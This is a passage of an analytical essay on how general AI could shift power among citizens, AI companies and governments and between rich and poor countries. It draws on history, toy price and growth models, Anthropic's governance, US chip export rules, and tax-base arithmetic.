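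Venezuela shows that having elections first is not always enough. It had held competitive elections since 1958 by the time it nationalised its oil in 1976, and democracy lasted another two decades before the country's rulers dismantled it. Norway isn't a full test of the intelligence curse, because its government has oil money but still needs its people. Most working-age Norwegians have jobs, and the government collects a great deal of tax from them.

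### When labour was scarce and people lost their freedom

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, so landlords everywhere needed the surviving peasants more than before. In England, Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but peasants left for better terms elsewhere, and serfdom faded over the next century and a half. In much of eastern Europe, lords instead later tied peasants to the land and demanded more unpaid work. Russia completed the process with its law code of 1649, which let landowners reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had left.

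The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that when land is plentiful and workers are scarce, free workers can demand nearly everything they produce, which leaves a landowner little to live on. He can get an income only by taking away their freedom to leave. Scarcity therefore makes peasants more valuable and coercing them more tempting. Domar accepted that his theory could not explain why serfdom did not return in England. The historian Robert Brenner thought that western peasants had stronger village communities, which helped them resist their lords together.

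The comparison between east and west is imperfect because much of the tightening of controls on workers in the east came a century or more after the plague. By then, landlords were growing grain to sell in the west, and eastern towns were too weak to shelter runaways. Still, the comparison shows that being needed does not guarantee rights. A worker has leverage only if she can refuse to work, and a lord with soldiers and a law against leaving can take away that ability.

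A ruler with general AI would at least have no reason to force people to work. The danger would be that the ruler neglects them or removes them from land that somebody else wants.

### People whom nobody needs

Pensioners are the obvious objection to the idea that people must be useful to keep their rights, since rich democracies support them although they bring in little money. But most of them earned their pensions while employers and governments still needed them. The German government that introduced pensions in 1889 wanted the loyalty of people who were still working.

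People who have been severely disabled since birth are a better counterexample. Many have never had a job and never will. Democracies still pay them an income, and most let them vote, though some countries exclude people who have a legal guardian. Voters support this partly out of self-interest, since some have disabled relatives and anyone might have a disabled child. Many also believe it would be wrong to abandon disabled people.

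Beliefs seem to have mattered for women's suffrage too. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute suffrage mostly to changing attitudes, because British suffragettes set off bombs but never came close to starting a revolution. Ticchi and Vindigni give more weight to women's work in wartime. But work alone is unlikely to explain suffrage, since Frenchwomen also kept factories running in the First World War and did not get the vote until the end of the Second.

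A particular person does not have to be useful to have political rights, but it is much harder to say whether people would keep those rights if most of them were not useful. About half of Americans, counting children, have no paid job at any one time, but nearly all of them used to work, will work later or live with someone who works. General AI could end that connection to work by leaving no large working population.

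Unlike disabled people, however, a majority can win an election without anybody's sympathy. Officials and soldiers still have to carry out the result, so political rights may be secure enough if the government needs the people in those posts, as long as they are drawn from the public and loyal to the law.

The Gulf monarchies come closest to not needing most of their citizens, because their income comes largely from oil and foreigners do much of the work. Kuwait's elected parliament had real power to question ministers until the emir suspended it in 2024. Even before the suspension, voters did not control the government, because the emir had always appointed the prime minister.

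### What automation would take away

Von Knebel's review brings these causes together with several others and asks what AI would do to each.

| What has helped democracy | What AI might do | What might offset this |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers needed mass armies | Drones replace soldiers | Wars still cost money, and taxpayers can ask for something in return |
| Employers needed educated workers | AI does skilled work | AI companies still compete for talented people, for now |
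| Rulers feared revolt | Surveillance finds plotters early | Cheap drones could arm rebels as well |
| The gap between rich and poor shrank, so the rich had less to fear from voters | Ownership of AI widens the gap | Faster growth makes democracies less likely to start declining |
| Democracies used information better than central planners | AI processes far more of it for a dictator | None that von Knebel identifies |

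He concludes that mass automation of work and rising inequality are the biggest threats to democracy, with automated armies and cheaper repression adding to them. He admits that democracy is too young, and the cases too few, for firm generalisations. Few people would want some of the possible ways to offset these threats, such as making sure that everyone could get armed drones.

The last row may be too pessimistic. Soviet planners lacked computing power, but they also received false figures from managers who were afraid to report failure. AI would fix the lack of computing power more easily than the false reporting, unless it also collected the figures.

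Von Knebel gives more reasons why new democracies would become rarer than why existing ones would fall. If dictatorships caught up with democracies in wealth and military power, fewer rulers would see a reason to adopt democracy. Voters in an established democracy would still have their constitution and courts, but they would be in more danger once a decline had begun. Von Knebel cites research finding that only a fifth of democracies that start becoming authoritarian avoid a complete breakdown.

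AI could also change dictatorships without affecting how much they need ordinary people. José Kaire, a political scientist who researches economic reform and repression, says in the interview *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that new sources of wealth let a ruler find new allies and rely less on established ones. He sees signs of this in China. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees AI, and the state has promoted companies that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If those companies' owners owe their success to Xi, he has less need to please generals and party officials. Kaire says nobody knows yet how far this has gone.

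In selectorate theory's terms, Xi would be replacing members of his winning coalition with people who have fewer other options. The public would be no less useful to him than before, but it would lose some protection if rivalry within the elite had been restraining him. Generals and officials who could remove a ruler have sometimes protected the public without intending to.

### What would settle the matter

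Researchers have good evidence that rulers sometimes gave people rights because they needed or feared those people, and reasonable evidence that oil money helps dictators stay in power. The claim that people lose their rights when they stop being useful is supported by a few suggestive cases and a plausible motive. Voting rights have long outlasted conscription, so countries with honest elections and independent courts would probably stay democratic for some years after wages collapsed. Whether they would stay democratic for generations is a guess.

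Researchers could run a better historical test by comparing democracies that found a lot of oil with similar ones that drilled and found little, since luck plays a large part in which countries find it. If the democracies that found oil later weakened their courts or elections more often, mainly where the state received the money, that would support the intelligence curse. But oil only reduces a state's need for its citizens' taxes. An oil-rich state still hires human police officers, and their loyalty may be what keeps its elections honest.

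AI will eventually make it possible to separate the effect of rulers' need for workers and taxpayers from the effect of their need for soldiers and officials. Some countries may automate most of their economies but keep people in the army, the police and the civil service, while others automate those too. If democracy survived in the first group and failed in the second, the need for soldiers and officials would matter more. If it failed equally in both, the loss of work and tax would be the more likely cause. If, over several elections, voters in fully automated countries kept removing governments that wanted to stay in power, the claim that political rights depend on being needed would be wrong.

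## Whether firms or governments gain the upper hand

Who collects the money from general AI will partly determine whether it affects politics the way oil has. The main candidates are the companies that develop it, the owners of chips and data centres, the firms that use it, their customers, and the state.

### Who keeps the savings

Suppose an insurer pays $100 in wages to have a claim assessed, and AI can do the same work for $5 of computing and electricity. If only one company sells such AI, it can charge just under $100 and keep almost all of the $95 saving, because the insurer's only alternative is to pay people. If several companies sell equally good AI, they undercut one another until the price is close to $5. Insurers then save about $95, which they pass on to policyholders because they compete with one another too.

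| Who competes | Price of the AI, per claim | Who gets the $95 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, many insurers | $100 | The developer |
| One developer, many insurers, and an older free model that costs $30 to run | $30 | The developer $25, policyholders $70 |
| Several developers, many insurers | $5 | Policyholders |
| Several developers, one insurer | $5 | The insurer |
| Several developers, many insurers, one owner of the chips | $100 | The chip owner |
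| Several developers, many insurers, and a tax of $40 a claim | $45 | The government $40, policyholders $55 |

The former claims assessor gets cheaper insurance in some rows and nothing in the others. She could still limit what a single developer charges, because if she offered to work for $60, the developer could not charge more.

If several developers compete, the $40 tax raises the price. A single developer already charging $100 would have to pay the tax out of its profits, because insurers would go back to human assessors if it raised its price. It would also have the most to spend on lobbying against the tax.

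### What keeps suppliers few

A price of $5 a claim covers the cost of running the AI but not of training it. Suppose each developer spends $10bn on training, the model stays useful for a year, and there are a billion claims to assess in that time. Two developers sharing the work equally would each need to charge an extra $20 a claim. Ten developers would each need to charge an extra $100, which would make them more expensive than human assessors. The market could therefore support at most nine developers.

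Imitation makes it harder for developers to recover these costs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run the model. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. A developer whose AI stopped improving would soon struggle to charge much for it.

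Customers may still find it expensive to leave. If moving to another developer would cost an insurer the equivalent of $20 a claim, its current supplier can charge $25 even when rivals charge $5. Before dismissing their assessors, insurers could protect themselves by signing long contracts or keeping two suppliers.

Developers also need chips and data centres, whose owners already receive much of what customers pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10bn, or almost 60% of revenue.

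*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to $417bn of future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800bn. Anthropic would still owe the lease payments if AI prices fell faster than sales grew.

### Carvalho's "AI black hole"

Carvalho thinks governments could turn a competitive industry into a very concentrated one. In his scenario, they fear falling behind China and badly need economic growth, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy, copyright and data. They also help pay for development and protect the models from theft.

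Next, governments limit competition. Rivalry reduces the profits that pay for research, and it may lead developers to neglect safety. A government in an arms race also cares more about having the best model than about having many good ones, so it backs a few leading companies.

Government backing lets those companies raise money cheaply and buy energy suppliers, chip makers and software firms. Other businesses want to join them because the rules are lighter and the state provides security. Firms that stay outside lay off their staff and reorganise around AI, and their AI suppliers then raise prices and take most of their profits. Accounting, customer support and consulting would be among the first to suffer. Carvalho calls this an "AI black hole" because a few companies would absorb much of the world economy.

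He also describes how it might not happen. He wrote in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap open model that rivalled the best American ones. If anyone could build general AI cheaply, developers would have little power over their customers. The profits might go instead to companies that build products on top of the models, just as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the equipment maker Cisco did. But governments could restrict cheap models on security grounds, which would protect the leading companies from competition.

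### What falling prices show

So far, prices have behaved more like those in a competitive market. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, which fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of using AI to assess a claim would fall from $5 this year to 38 cents next year.

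*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms. Both estimates are for the cost of answering test questions. An insurer also has to pay someone to check the AI's decisions, and that cost has probably fallen much less.

The timing of price declines also suggests competition. When a model first reaches a new score, the cost of matching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability before rivals catch up. Investors could also be subsidising low prices, although Anthropic's positive margin suggests that this is not the main explanation for its own.

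Open models may threaten the leading companies less than they seem to. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leaders' own models also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance. That is a good reason to expect the leaders to keep their customers, but it doesn't show that they can charge those customers much more than the models cost to run.

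Staying in front has become far more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433m on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and was spending at a rate of nearly $40bn a year by the third quarter of 2026. Carvalho's scenario is therefore more plausible if customers always need the newest model. But if a certain level of ability is enough to do nearly all human work, and imitators continue to catch up within a year or so, the first company to reach that level would soon lose its monopoly.

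A developer could escape this pattern if its AI improved the next version so quickly that rivals fell further behind. Mowshowitz describes this kind of self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Prices could keep falling if several companies succeed at about the same time, but if only one does, past prices will be a poor guide to future prices.

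### What governments and companies can do to each other

Governments can tax companies, regulate them, stop buying from them or send police to their data centres. Companies have engineers whom governments struggle to hire, and they know more than governments do about what their models can do. They can also refuse to provide a service, and Carvalho worries that they could secretly give a disfavoured customer a worse version of an AI system, which would be hard to prove. He also expects governments that have lost income tax to depend on AI companies for revenue, which would give those companies a say in how the money was spent.

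A dispute in early 2026 tested some of these powers. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Anthropic kept growing without the government's goodwill, but its refusal gave it much less leverage than a monopoly would have had, because the government could turn to another supplier.

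Firms and the US government were cooperating by September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

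The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

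The companies have given up little, since they hire the auditors and the standards are internal. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise to a president could lose business, because his administration awards contracts and decides which chips companies may export. Officials could also use the accord as the basis for a law later.

### Who controls Anthropic

Governments often influence companies through shareholders such as public pension funds. That would be difficult at Anthropic, which sold about $93.5bn of shares to the public but warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes (Anthropic, 2026).

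In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. The founders keep that 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more shares or they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

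A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic that normally carry no vote, so their influence comes more from supplying the company with computing power than from their shares.

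In selectorate theory's terms, the public shareholders belong to the selectorate but almost never to the winning coalition. Their votes would matter if the founders could not reach a majority, because the founders' votes would then be split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The structure could help Anthropic put safety before profit, since investors cannot replace the board for doing so. But outsiders who distrust the founders and trustees would have to rely on the law.

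### Money in elections

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who writes those laws. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, said it had raised $125m in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20m donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. Both sums predate most of the 2026 election campaign, so the industry's total spending was probably higher.

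Anthropic's donation was only about 0.1% of its third-quarter revenue. It and its larger rivals could afford to give far more. For now, some of the industry's donations fund opposing campaigns, so politicians can accept help from one part of the industry while regulating another. If a few companies absorbed the others, as Carvalho fears, politicians would lose that choice.

### If the state and the companies merge

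Carvalho's scenario ends with the leading AI companies becoming part of the security state, alongside intelligence agencies and defence contractors. This could happen without the government buying them. The companies could rely on the government for money, permits and protection from rivals, while officials relied on the companies for revenue, weapons and the software that ran the civil service.

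Shared ownership could bring firms and governments even closer. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) warns that a fund holding stakes in AI companies might protect them from regulation and competition. If the state owned a fifth of a company, a safety rule that cut the company's value by $50bn would cost the state $10bn.

If the same small group controlled both companies and government, citizens would lose the protection they get from conflict between the two. Today, a court can stop a company from misusing people's data, and a company can challenge a government order to hand that data over. After a merger, someone whose AI access had been cut off might have no other supplier and no independent regulator to complain to. A journalist investigating the group might need its software to do her work. The merged state would also have the income, and possibly the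 machine police, that could let it stop depending on the public.

A government's victory over its AI companies is good for citizens only if they can still control the government, so elections and independent courts would make a large difference. Norway's government owns most of the country's largest oil company but still answers to voters, and a similar arrangement for AI could send much of the $95 to the public. In China, closer ties between the government and AI companies are more likely to strengthen the ruler.

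### Signs of which side is gaining

The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A law with penalties would strengthen the government's position, especially if government staff could test the models themselves instead of relying on the companies' auditors.

| What to watch | Companies gaining | Government gaining | The two merging |
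|---|---|---|---|
| Safety deadlines | Companies miss them without penalty | Officials punish companies that miss them | Officials excuse favoured companies |
| Refusals to provide a service | The government drops its demand | The government uses another supplier or wins in court | Companies stop refusing |
| Tax | Profits grow much faster than the tax on them | Tax takes a growing share of profits | Companies help decide how the government spends the money |
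| Competition | Suppliers raise prices for firms that can't switch | Competition authorities block mergers | Security rules ban rivals and open models |

Changes in who can refuse whom would reveal more about whether firms or governments were gaining power than falling AI prices would. If a government could no longer run its tax office or army without one company's permission, that company would have the upper hand even if it charged very little. Falling prices alone would not show that governments were winning, because the gains might be going to customers or to firms that use AI.

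## How the gains divide between countries

Most governments have no leading AI company to tax, regulate or bargain with. Their citizens would use general AI mainly as customers, so their gains would depend on what they could still sell. Many poor countries now sell raw materials, or goods made with a lot of cheap labour.

### Why poor countries could catch up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to underused labour. A rich country needs new technology before its workers can produce much more, while a poor one can import machines and methods that already exist. For example, a farmhand who moves to a sewing factory may produce several times as much without any new invention.

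*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) gives the example of South Korea. Half a century ago, advisers told the country to stick to growing rice. It promoted industry instead, starting with simple exports that low-wage workers could make and then moving to complex ones. The factories earned foreign currency and tax revenue, and workers learned skills that later industries needed. But the strategy depended on foreign buyers finding Korean workers cheaper than machines.

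### When machines do the work

Suppose a rich country has $160,000 of capital per person and a poor one has $10,000. As long as production needs workers, income per person is 100 times the square root of capital per person, which is $40,000 in the rich country and $10,000 in the poor one. Another $1,000 of equipment per person raises yearly income by nearly $500 in the poor country but only $125 in the rich one, where workers already have plenty of equipment. Each country saves a fifth of its income, and a twentieth of its capital wears out every year. The rich country's saving therefore only replaces what wears out, while the poor country keeps adding equipment.

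Now suppose machines can do all the work, wages are too small to matter, and each dollar of capital yields a dollar of income a year in either country.

| Income per person | Rich country | Poor country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers needed, at the start | $40,000 | $10,000 | 4 to 1 |
| Workers needed, after 20 years | $40,000 | $22,000 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Full automation, at the start | $160,000 | $10,000 | 16 to 1 |
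| Full automation, after 20 years | $2.6m | $164,000 | 16 to 1 |

Automation makes poor countries much richer, but they stop catching up with rich ones, because an extra machine is no longer more useful where there are fewer machines per person. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Foreigners might build robot factories in poor countries, but the profits would go to the foreign owners.

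Some countries could become poorer outright. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, rich countries own the capital and a poor country supplies labour in the form of goods such as shirts. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α),

where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. New machines that take over some of the work raise α. With two units of capital per worker, raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 increases output by 7% but cuts wages by 8%. With ten units, output rises by 26% and wages by 8%, because workers are then so scarce that saving on them helps everyone.

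Higher profits would also lead owners to build more machines. Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers eventually gain if production needs only capital and labour and investors keep requiring the same return. If production also needs something scarce, such as land, the owners of that resource may take the gains and leave workers permanently worse off. People in a country that sells textiles to buy food could go hungry long before any recovery.

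In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz were thinking mainly of factories. AI has since advanced faster at office work than at factory work, so countries that export programming and customer service, such as India and the Philippines, may lose sales before garment exporters do. Korinek and Stiglitz thought China might be among the winners because it no longer relies on cheap labour. Its workforce is also shrinking, so some of the workers machines replace can retire. Many African countries, by contrast, have fast-growing workforces and need far more jobs.

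### What cheap AI could do for everyone else

A country gains from trade when the prices of its imports fall faster than the prices of its exports. Suppose it sells $100 of shirts and buys ten courses of medicine at $10 each. If machines halve the price of shirts, the same shirts sell for $50. That buys 25 courses if medicine becomes 80% cheaper, but only about six if it becomes 20% cheaper.

Cheap AI should do the most good where a service barely exists today. A system that reads X-rays may replace a radiologist in Boston, but in a district that has never had one, it takes nobody's job. The same is true of an AI tutor for children in a class of 80. The district would still need electricity, an X-ray machine and drugs, and someone to pay for them.

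Korinek and Stiglitz worried that private companies would keep knowledge about AI to themselves, whereas governments had paid for much of the research behind earlier technologies and made it public. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have weakened that concern. But if machines could already do the work, better health and schooling would do less for growth than they did in South Korea, because they would improve people's lives without making them worth hiring.

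Countries could also gain from their energy and minerals. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income. Even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income would probably not pass 5% for a long time. Foreigners own much of the resource wealth there, including about half of South Africa's. AI could also reduce demand for some resources, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

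Resource owners might eventually do much better. If machines can replace workers completely and keep multiplying, land and minerals become scarce, and in Korinek and Stiglitz's model their owners receive all the long-run gains. Trammell and Patel expect the same long-run outcome but think resource owners' share may stay low for a long time.

### Who holds the computing power

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch's data, puts China's share in 2026 at around 11%, measured by the electricity the chips use. China's share of actual computing is probably lower, because its own chips do less computing per unit of electricity. The forecast assumes that Europe will own only about 5% in 2031.

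Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%. These shares are based on where the clusters are located, which can differ from who owns them, since an American company can own a data centre in Abu Dhabi. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, the two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train the most advanced models.

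The United States doesn't control the whole supply chain, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. China's minerals give it leverage. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China agreed in late 2025 to suspend new export controls on rare earths in return for the United States suspending, for one year, a rule that extended trade restrictions to more companies. Few poor countries with minerals dominate a market enough to strike such a bargain.

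### The rule on remote access

The United States has both tightened and loosened its limits on selling chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips and began to consider them case by case (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, because existing controls covered shipping a chip but not using it over the internet. Many members of Congress called this a loophole.

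A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

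Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether the company diverted Nvidia chips to China.

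BIS (2026) says the rule stops companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

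The rule could delay Chinese developers without stopping them. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such chips. The rule also limits what other countries can gain by hosting data centres. Malaysia can collect rent, electricity payments and tax from them, but their owners may need permission from Washington to serve a large Chinese customer.

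### Training on rivals' outputs

Export controls do little to stop distillation, in which a developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own to imitate the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

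Reuters reported that Chinese officials, in talks in July, defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account shows how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

In October, the United States also ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry objected and said China puts equal weight on development and security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

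This dispute also affects other countries. If distillation helps Chinese companies release good open models, a hospital in Kenya gets cheaper AI and American developers have less power to raise prices. But if distillation reduces the profit from new models too much, developers may invest less in them, and everyone may wait longer for improvements.

### Losing the tax base to another country

Suppose 1,000 accounting clerks earn $10m a year between them. Their government taxes wages at 20% and company profits at 25%. A foreign company's AI can do the clerks' work for $1m, and none of them finds another job.

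| Who gets the $9m saving | Wage tax | Tax on local profits | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign AI company, by charging $10m | −$2m | No change | −$2m |
| The clerks' local employers | −$2m | +$2.25m | +$0.25m |
| Local customers, through lower prices | −$2m | No change | −$2m |
| Foreign clients who used to buy the clerks' services | −$2m | No change | −$2m |

Foreign AI does not always reduce a country's tax revenue. If local employers keep the saving from using it, the government can collect more tax than before, and if local customers get the saving, a sales tax could recover some of it. The government loses the most revenue when the foreign AI company or foreign clients keep the saving, because nobody at home has gained anything it can tax.

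Korinek and Stiglitz point out that governments have traditionally taxed labour more heavily than anything else, so when machines replace workers, revenue falls just as more people need help. Poor countries also find it harder to raise other taxes, because much of their economy is informal. Digital payments could help, since a taxi app records fares that drivers might not have declared.

Taxing machines at home could drive them abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. She puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she has twice as much there as in the first country after around a decade, but if it earns 100%, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they would not need a skilled local workforce. Governments would be under pressure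 to undercut one another's taxes unless they agreed on a common one.

### Whether autocracies could outgrow democracies

In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discusses how the gains might divide between countries. The question arises partly because, as he and Patel argue in an essay, a country's growth under full automation would depend on how much it saved.

If the rich country in the earlier example still needed workers, saving 30% of its income instead of 20% would eventually raise that income from $40,000 to $60,000, where it would stop growing. Under full automation, the same change would raise its growth rate from 15% a year to 25% for as long as it kept saving 30%. After 20 years, it would be more than five times as rich as an identical country that still saved 20%. A country that started with a sixteenth of its rival's capital could catch up in about 33 years if it saved 30%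 and its rival saved 20%.

Autocrats might be able to force people to consume less and save more, while voters might prefer to spend more now. China saves more than 40% of its national income and the United States less than 20%. Autocrats would also need talented people less, and such people can emigrate or demand more freedom. Trammell and Patel warn that the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and could then threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it.

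The record of autocracies gives only limited support to this worry. *The Personalist Penalty* finds that autocracies with strong institutions have grown about as fast as democracies, while those that concentrate power in one person or a small elite have grown more slowly, partly because of low private investment. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci, 2025) uses the term "autocratic gamble" because growth has varied more among autocracies than among democracies. Max Roser, who founded Our World in Data, warns that comparing China's growth with that of rich democracies confuses catching up with advancing the technological frontier.

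All this evidence comes from economies that needed workers. A state that owned the machines could invest without winning private investors' trust, which would remove one cause of slow growth under personal rule. But a ruler who needs only a few supporters may prefer to spend the money on luxuries for them rather than invest it. Democracies can also choose to save, as Norway does with its oil money. They could even share income through a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, which Trammell and Patel note would not discourage saving in their basic model. Full automation would make differences in saving matter much more, but it does not follow that autocrats would be the ones who saved.

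### Evidence from trade, prices and growth

If catch-up growth is ending, poorer countries without large resource exports should stop growing faster than richer ones. A few years of slow growth would be weak evidence, because debt crises and trade disputes also slow growth. The evidence would be stronger if poor countries kept importing modern equipment without the hiring that used to follow, or if garment orders moved to automated factories in rich countries while wages in Bangladesh stayed low.

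Economists could use prices to check whether poor countries were gaining as customers, by tracking how much medicine, schooling and computing each country can buy with a fixed quantity of its exports. If that amount kept rising, a country's people could be better off even while the country fell further behind rich ones.

GDP alone could mislead, because it counts what a country produces, including profits that go to foreign owners. Multinational companies distort Ireland's GDP so much that its statisticians publish a separate measure of national income. If data centres and robot factories raised a poor country's GDP but not its residents' income, most of the gains would be going abroad.

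The worry that autocracies could outgrow their rivals by making their people save depends on growth following investment more closely than it does now. If countries with high saving kept growing faster than others year after year, without more workers or better-educated ones, the supply of machines would be replacing the supply of labour as the limit on growth. If extra investment still brought smaller and smaller returns, workers or something else would be scarce, and forced saving alone would not be enough for a country to outgrow its rivals.

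## Proposals for sharing the gains

Governments already redistribute a large part of each year's income, but they raise much of the money by taxing work. If machines did nearly all the work, a government that wanted to support people would have to tax something else, own assets that produce income, or persuade companies to give money away.

### How much tax comes from work

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) reports that individual income tax and payroll taxes supplied 84% of American federal revenue in 2024. That figure overstates the government's dependence on wages, because individual income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. The OECD (2025) reports that personal income tax supplies almost a quarter of tax revenue in the average member country, and social security contributions supply about another quarter. Both have been growing, and social security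 contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 member countries between 2023 and 2024, according to the OECD.

Governments usually tax income from capital more lightly than income from work. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes that the US federal government would collect about 15% of new capital income from AI. It collects an average of 25.9% of the income of the best-off fifth of households.

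The table below shows an invented economy that taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%.

| | Total income | Labour share | Tax revenue | Workers' take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | 60% | $24 | $42 |
| Labour share falls, no growth | $100 | 20% | $18 | $14 |
| Labour share falls, economy doubles | $200 | 20% | $36 | $28 |
| Wages disappear, economy doubles | $200 | 0% | $30 | $0 |

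In the third row, the government has $12 more than at the start, but workers have lost $14. Even if the government gave them all the extra revenue, they would still be worse off, although the economy has doubled in size. If it taxed capital income at 30% too, its extra revenue would be $36, more than enough to make up their loss.

ITIF's *Taxing AI compute would be a mistake* argues that the tax base is in little danger. It estimates that labour's share of income would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before revenue fell. In the year to mid-2026, labour's share of American business income fell unusually fast, but by less than two points. This is a good argument against expecting revenue to collapse soon, but revenue can keep growing and still fall short of what displaced workers have lost. The Yale Budget Lab projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216bn to federal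 revenue in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its 2026 share of income.

Raising taxes on the wages that remain would not help for long. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output:

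(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when workers earn 60% of income, but 18% when they earn 20%, and 5% when they earn 5%.

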